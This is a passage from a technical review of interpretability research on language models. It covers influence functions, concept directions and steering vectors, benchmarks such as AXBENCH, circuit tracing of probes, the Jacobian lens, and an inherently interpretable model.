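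The most influential examples for induction heads were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of the same few letters. We could have guessed this from what the heads do, and the same is true of the results of a similar experiment by Wang and Murfet, which used susceptibilities. More surprisingly, the same data seem to affect induction heads as a group. The influential examples for one induction head overlapped strongly with those for others, and changing the training on these examples affected all of these heads.

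Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the repetitive patterns and write programs that generate new examples of them. Adding these examples raised induction scores by 10 to 16% in all four models. Patterns found with the smallest model helped the largest model more (9.8%) than patterns found with the largest model itself (2.6%).

However, the influential examples determined when the heads formed, not whether they formed. Models trained with and without them ended up with similar scores, and induction heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the examples in a short stretch of training. So a list of influential documents can be correct even if removing those documents would not remove the mechanism. The same may be true of some of the behaviours that Rosser and Lee could not filter out.

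Repeating the influential data also improved in-context learning, measured by how much better the model predicts later tokens in a long text than early ones. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But repetitive data could improve induction heads and in-context learning separately, and they accept that hidden common causes remain possible. Their method also applies to sparse-autoencoder features, but those results are preliminary.

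### Influence functions for building steering vectors

Influence functions can also help build a steering intervention. A mean difference counts all its examples equally, including those that barely express the concept. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives more weight to examples with a high influence on the concept, measured by how much more likely the model is to produce a completion that contains it ("striding giraffe") than one that doesn't ("soaring cloud"). These examples come from the steering dataset, so the method does not trace anything to the documents the model was originally trained on.

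Because EK-FAC treats each layer separately, every example gets a different influence $I_m$ at each layer. After standardising these scores, Dixon and colleagues turn them into weights

$$w_m=\frac{e^{I_m/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{I_k/\tau}}$$

where a large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal and a small one puts almost all the weight on the most influential example. They then stretch and shift each coordinate of the activations so that ordinary text comes to resemble the weighted examples. To suppress a concept, they move activations the other way, from the weighted examples towards ordinary text.

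With LinEAS, a method that trains the adjustments at all layers together, weighting lowered the share of toxic continuations from 9.5 to 1.8% in Gemma 2 2B and from 10.1 to 5.2% in Llama 3.2 3B, without reducing accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With a simpler method that computes each layer's adjustment directly, weighting sometimes made results much worse. When the aim was to make Llama mention objects such as balloons, the success rate fell from 25.1 to 2.9% and MMLU accuracy from 43 to 29%, where guessing gives 25%. Dixon and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal side effects, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

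Dixon and colleagues also compared influence scores with projections on a mean difference. The rank correlation was 0.317 across examples and 0.504 across layers. If all the simplifications in the derivation of the probe score held, the two rankings should agree much better. But they computed influence on the probability of completions, not on a projection, and estimated curvature from only 100 Wikipedia extracts, so the simplifications may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

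### What would settle how far the link holds

For a training document to influence a behaviour through a concept direction, training on the document has to change the activation along that direction, and that change has to affect what the model does. Most of the retraining experiments measured only the behaviour. If researchers also measured the projection of activations onto the direction on new prompts after retraining, they could tell which step failed.

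| After removing the top-ranked documents | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Projection and behaviour both fall more than with random removal | Both parts of the link hold |
| Only the projection falls | The documents affect the direction, but the direction does not control the behaviour |
| Only the behaviour falls | The documents matter, but through something other than this direction |
| Neither falls | The ranking is wrong, or no small set of documents is responsible |

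To distinguish the two explanations in the last row, researchers could plant documents that teach an invented habit, such as ending every answer with a particular proverb. They would vary how many documents contain the habit and whether the model had already learned it in earlier training. If filtering worked for a new habit but not for one already in the model, the persona explanation would gain support. If filtering failed only when many documents contained the habit, the problem would be how widely it is spread. Each condition would need several training runs, with random removals of the same size for comparison.

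The same experiment could test the derivation by ranking the documents with every score, from Concept Influence to the plain probe. Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence, the plain probe and the projection difference, but not the intermediate scores, which set only the Hessian or only $M$ to the identity. Removing the top-ranked documents under each score would show which simplification reduces accuracy the most, and whether that depends on how much the documents resemble the test prompts.

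Finding the documents that created a direction calls for a different target. Let $\bar a^+$ and $\bar a^-$ be the average activations on texts with and without the concept, and let $u$ be a fixed vector of length one along their difference in the finished model. The separation

$$s(\theta)=u\cdot\left[\bar a^+(\theta)-\bar a^-(\theta)\right]$$

depends smoothly on the weights, so an influence function can predict how a document changes it. A document that shifts all texts along $u$ by the same amount would raise the projection but leave the separation unchanged. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results suggest computing this influence very early in pretraining, where the directions first appear, and then repeating that stretch of training without the top-ranked documents. If the direction formed just as quickly, no small set of documents would be responsible for it. If it formed late or not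 at all, researchers would have traced a direction to its source.

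## What happens when several methods are applied to the same concepts?

Most of the experiments so far compared two methods at a time, often on different concepts and models. Researchers can also apply many methods to the same concepts and score the results the same way. The methods might agree or disagree, or combining them might reveal something that no single method does.

### Similar detectors, very different steering

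*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a dozen methods on two 2024 models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features.

Supervised methods got 144 training texts per concept. Half were answers containing the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, and half were ordinary answers written by Gemma. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, such a text might mention a savings bank.

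In the steering test, Gemma answered ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any zero makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength using half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

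The paper also introduced its own method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction $w$ for both tasks. The detection score of an activation $h$ is $w\cdot h$, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method multiplies $w$ by the average of the highest detection scores in the text, adds the result to the activations, and adjusts $w$ to make the model more likely to write the texts that contain the concept. The table gives averages over the four layers.

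| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Representation engineering | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
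| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | – |

The mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 detected concepts about equally well, with no statistically significant differences. But the mean difference steered more than twice as well as the probe, and ReFT-r1 more than five times as well. Similar detection performance is therefore weak evidence of similar steering performance, as one would expect if steering depends on what the later layers compute.

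Even the agreement on detection is weak evidence of a shared direction. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so most of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone. Such easy concepts may also explain why the mean difference matched the probe here, when it was clearly worse at detecting truthfulness and sentiment in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. In addition, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a direction could partly reflect the difference between the two models' styles. Steering with it would then push Gemma towards GPT-4o mini's style.

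The two rows for sparse autoencoders differ in how the feature was chosen. Picking the feature that best detected the concept in the training texts raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study by Arad and colleagues that may explain this. The study found that the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output are almost entirely different, and that sparse autoencoders steer well if researchers select the right features.

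The low score for representation engineering also reflects how Wu and colleagues applied it. They paired activations at random, so about half of the pairs compared two texts of the same kind, whereas Zou and colleagues had used a template that drew the model's attention to the concept. A steering vector trained directly on the positive texts scored only 0.026, although trained vectors nearly matched fine-tuning in the psychopathy test by Xu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues fixed the vector length for the other methods but left it free for this one, because they found the vector hard to use at a fixed length. Its score may therefore reflect how they set the strength more than how well such vectors can steer.

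ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect a concept and steer the model reasonably well, but only after it is trained for both. This doesn't show that the model already had a single direction for each concept. ReFT-r1 also fell well behind prompting in the larger model. These rankings date from early 2025, and newer methods or models may have changed them.

### Different directions that produce the same word

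It is hard to compare interventions when a probe produces one score, the logit lens a list of tokens and a sparse autoencoder thousands of feature strengths. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, therefore put these methods into a common form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into readable values $z$, the researcher changes one of them to get $z'$, and a decoder turns the result back into an activation:

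$$z=\sigma(xD),\qquad \hat x'=z'D^{-1}$$

Here $D$ is a matrix with one column per readable value, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that often does nothing. A sparse autoencoder already has both halves. The logit lens has only an encoder, in which $D$ holds the unembedding vectors, so Bhalla and colleagues used the pseudoinverse of $D$ as its decoder. With the full pseudoinverse, raising the value of token $i$ adds a multiple of

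$$\Big(\sum_j\gamma_j\gamma_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\gamma_i$$

to the activation, where $\gamma_j$ is the vector of token $j$. If the token vectors average to zero, the sum is proportional to their covariance. The decoder then performs the conversion from probe direction to steering vector that Park, Choe and Veitch derived. Bhalla and colleagues used a low-rank version, which leaves out the directions in which token vectors vary least. For probes, they added the probe direction without any conversion, so the lens had an advantage.

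The study tested ten topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the output. To compare methods fairly, the study measured how far each one moved the activation relative to the activation's length. A language model rated the coherence of the text, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

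Interventions with the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time while keeping the text nearly as coherent as usual. The tuned lens, which adds a learned linear map to the logit lens, succeeded about 60% of the time. Probes classified all their test sentences correctly, but intervening with them required much larger changes to get reasonable results. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the training data, though the missing conversion could also have contributed. Prompting worked better than any of these interventions.

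The test suited the lenses because success meant producing a particular word, and lens edits are designed to raise a chosen word's score. No intervention worked consistently across models for broader concepts (religious language, gendered language and French), and the logit lens couldn't be used for French.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the directions in which the methods moved the activations. Probes and steering vectors moved them in similar directions, as did the two lenses. Edits with sparse autoencoders were somewhat similar in direction to those with probes and steering vectors, but nearly perpendicular to the lens edits, even when all the methods succeeded. This may be because the lenses find what the model is about to write, while the other methods find what has already appeared in the text. Methods could therefore succeed while moving the activations in different directions,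 as Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument would predict when the only measurement is one behavioural score.

### Steering one concept moves others

Neither benchmark tests whether steering one concept changes another. To test this, Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B activations from 382,459 of these sentences, and used another 1,007 for testing.

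The features looked well separated at first because most of them predicted only one concept, although it usually took about ten features to recover a concept fully. Mueller and colleagues then steered with the feature that correlated best with each concept, setting it to five times its maximum activation. They used probes in the last layer to measure how the log odds of every concept changed.

Steering usually strengthened the intended concept but also changed others. The selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total change in all values of the other concepts. Its average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and how strongly the concepts correlated in the training data. At 0.25, the other values together changed four times as much as the target, though each may have changed less than the target.

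When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00. So the side effects didn't come from interactions between features, which could make them easier to correct. Suppose feature A raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of the past tense by 1, and feature B raises only the log odds of the past tense, by 2. If effects also grow in proportion to steering strength, adding A and subtracting half of B would change only the sentiment.

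The results show that features can respond to separate concepts and still affect other concepts when used for steering. However, the results come from short artificial sentences, and the last-layer probes may have detected changes that would not affect the model's text. The main experiment steered only with sparse-autoencoder features, so it is unclear whether steering with mean differences or probe directions would have smaller side effects.

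### Finding out what a probe detects

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) combines a probe with circuit tracing rather than comparing the two. Circuit tracing estimates how much earlier parts of a model contributed to a number, normally the score of the next token. But a model can detect something that doesn't affect its next token. If a prompt says that a harassment report included a toxic quote and that the platform took action, the model may continue with a harmless word such as "removed". Tracing that word might not reveal how the model detected the toxicity.

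Palit and colleagues trace the probe's score instead. Kowal and colleagues made the same substitution when they used a concept direction as the target of an influence function. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe at every layer and choose the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, a network that approximates their outputs as sums of a few learned features.
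3. Work backwards from the probe's score through these sums, recording which features contributed to it and by how much.
4. Build a second graph for the next token's score, remove the features that appear in only one of the two graphs, and measure both scores again.

The table shows the results for toxicity in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Features removed | Average probe score | Prompts where the next token changed |
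|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those in both graphs | 36.5 | 38% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms recognise toxicity and choose the next token. Some of this separation is unsurprising, because features are missing from the token's graph only if the tracing found them unimportant for that token. Removing the probe's own features lowered its score by 60%, which is more informative. The test covered only one token, so these features might still affect what the model writes later.

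The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of cases in Gemma, and in Llama 3.2 1B it barely changed the probe's score.

Palit and colleagues also used the traces to see what the probes had learned. Two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal that they could trace to individual features. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other responds to swear words and slurs. So the probe seems to rely heavily on particular words, although its training data paired contexts to prevent this. For truthfulness, one of the most informative features responds to place names. The dataset includes false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin".

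The probe's accuracy could not have revealed this, and a list of features would not have shown which ones the probe relied on, so combining the methods worked better here than using either alone. However, the combination can find only features that the transcoder has learned.

The shape of the graphs also predicted how accurate a probe would be at a given layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This figure may be too high. Palit and colleagues kept each layer's data together when they tested the prediction, but the training set could still include neighbouring layers of the same concept, which tend to have similar graphs.

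### One set of vectors for reading and steering

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the same vectors to read concepts and to change them. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, averages the effect of an activation at layer $\ell$ on the final activations at the same and later positions:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

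The average covers 1,000 prompts. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is the J-lens vector of one token. Its dot product with an activation measures how strongly that activation inclines the model to produce the token, now or later. Adding the vector to the activation makes the model more inclined to produce the token. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. De Senneville and colleagues derived a similar direction for a model that reads images, but for one kind of question at a time.

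The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the strengths of two J-lens vectors in its activations, one for the item it had chosen and one for another item. For example, if the activation is (3, 1, 5) and the two vectors lie along the first two axes, the swap gives (1, 3, 5). After they swapped "Soccer" and "Rugby", Claude said it had thought of rugby. Across all categories, the new item started outside the model's ten most likely answers and reached the top five in 88% of trials.

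They then computed a mean difference for each concept by recording the activation after a request such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this difference into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. But when they scaled both parts to the same length and repeated the exchange, it succeeded in 59% of trials with the J-lens part and 5% with the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-lens strengths at their original values throughout the model, the remainder no longer had any effect.

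Here too, combining methods shows more than using each one alone, because it identifies which part of a mean difference controls the answer. Earlier evidence that gradient-based directions steer well came from images and a grid world, and this result extends it to a large model answering in text.

The result has two limitations. The J-lens is defined by its effect on words, so it has an advantage when the task is to name something, as the logit lens had in the tests by Bhalla and colleagues. Scaling both parts to equal length also helped the smaller one. It holds 6.5% of the variance, which makes it about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the researchers had to enlarge it roughly four times, while the remainder hardly changed.

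Another experiment suggests that the vectors do more than make the model say a word immediately. The researchers added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, which asked Claude whether it could detect an implanted thought. Claude mentioned lightning only when it named the thought, not at the start of its answer.

The J-lens can also miss information the model uses. When Claude continued a story told in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" was not among the top J-lens tokens. It appeared there only when Claude was asked when the events took place. A probe for tense might have detected it in both cases. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked Claude's J-lens representations, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its higher-order abilities. The vectors therefore seem to cover only part of what the model does.

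### Training a model to be explained

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, think the underlying problem is applying interpretability methods after training. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so a model need not use the concepts that a probe can find. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random autoencoders do as well as trained ones on some tests. Removing a word to measure its importance can also create an input unlike anything in the model's training data.

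Their company, Guide Labs, therefore built an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, that links its output to input words, concepts and training texts. It learns to fill in masked words, so a missing word is a normal input for it. The team also labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text using a list of about 33,000 concepts. Just before the unembedding matrix, the model splits its activation into

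$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

where $k_i$ is the strength of a labelled concept and $K_i$ its vector. The second sum does the same for concepts without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. A labelled concept contributes $k_i\,K_i\cdot W_y$ to the score of token $y$, where $W_y$ is the token's unembedding vector. If $k_i$ is 0.8 and the dot product is 2.5, the contribution is 2, and setting $k_i$ to zero lowers the score by exactly 2.

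The equation is exact only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, so one could write the same equation for any model with any set of vectors. Steerling differs in its training, which teaches it to predict the concept labels and randomly removes part of $\varepsilon$ so that it can't rely on the remainder. How much the concepts explain depends on how much of a token's score comes from the labelled ones.

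Even this model uses different components for reading and steering. A small network reads the strength $k_i$ from the activation, and the vector $K_i$ changes the output. Training connects the two, so the network doesn't need to read along the direction of $K_i$.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and that the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale. These are the company's own results.

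The link to training data is the weakest of the three. Steerling retrieves the training passages whose representations are most similar to those of its output, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened without training on them. Madsen and colleagues call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They say retrieval is meaningful when the similarity reflects the model's own representations. But the index contains representations from a different model, so they first have to map Steerling's into that model's space, and the results depend on how well the mapping works.

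They rejected influence functions because inverting the Hessian is infeasible at their scale. Exact inversion is infeasible, but Grosse and colleagues used an approximation on a model more than six times as large. The greater obstacle may be computing gradients for more than a trillion training tokens, since Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of their data.

An option that needs less compute would be to retrieve a shortlist of training passages that resemble the output and estimate each one's influence on a concept's strength $k_i$. Because $k_i$ directly affects Steerling's output, this would connect individual passages to a concept that the model uses. It would miss passages that affect the concept without resembling the output.
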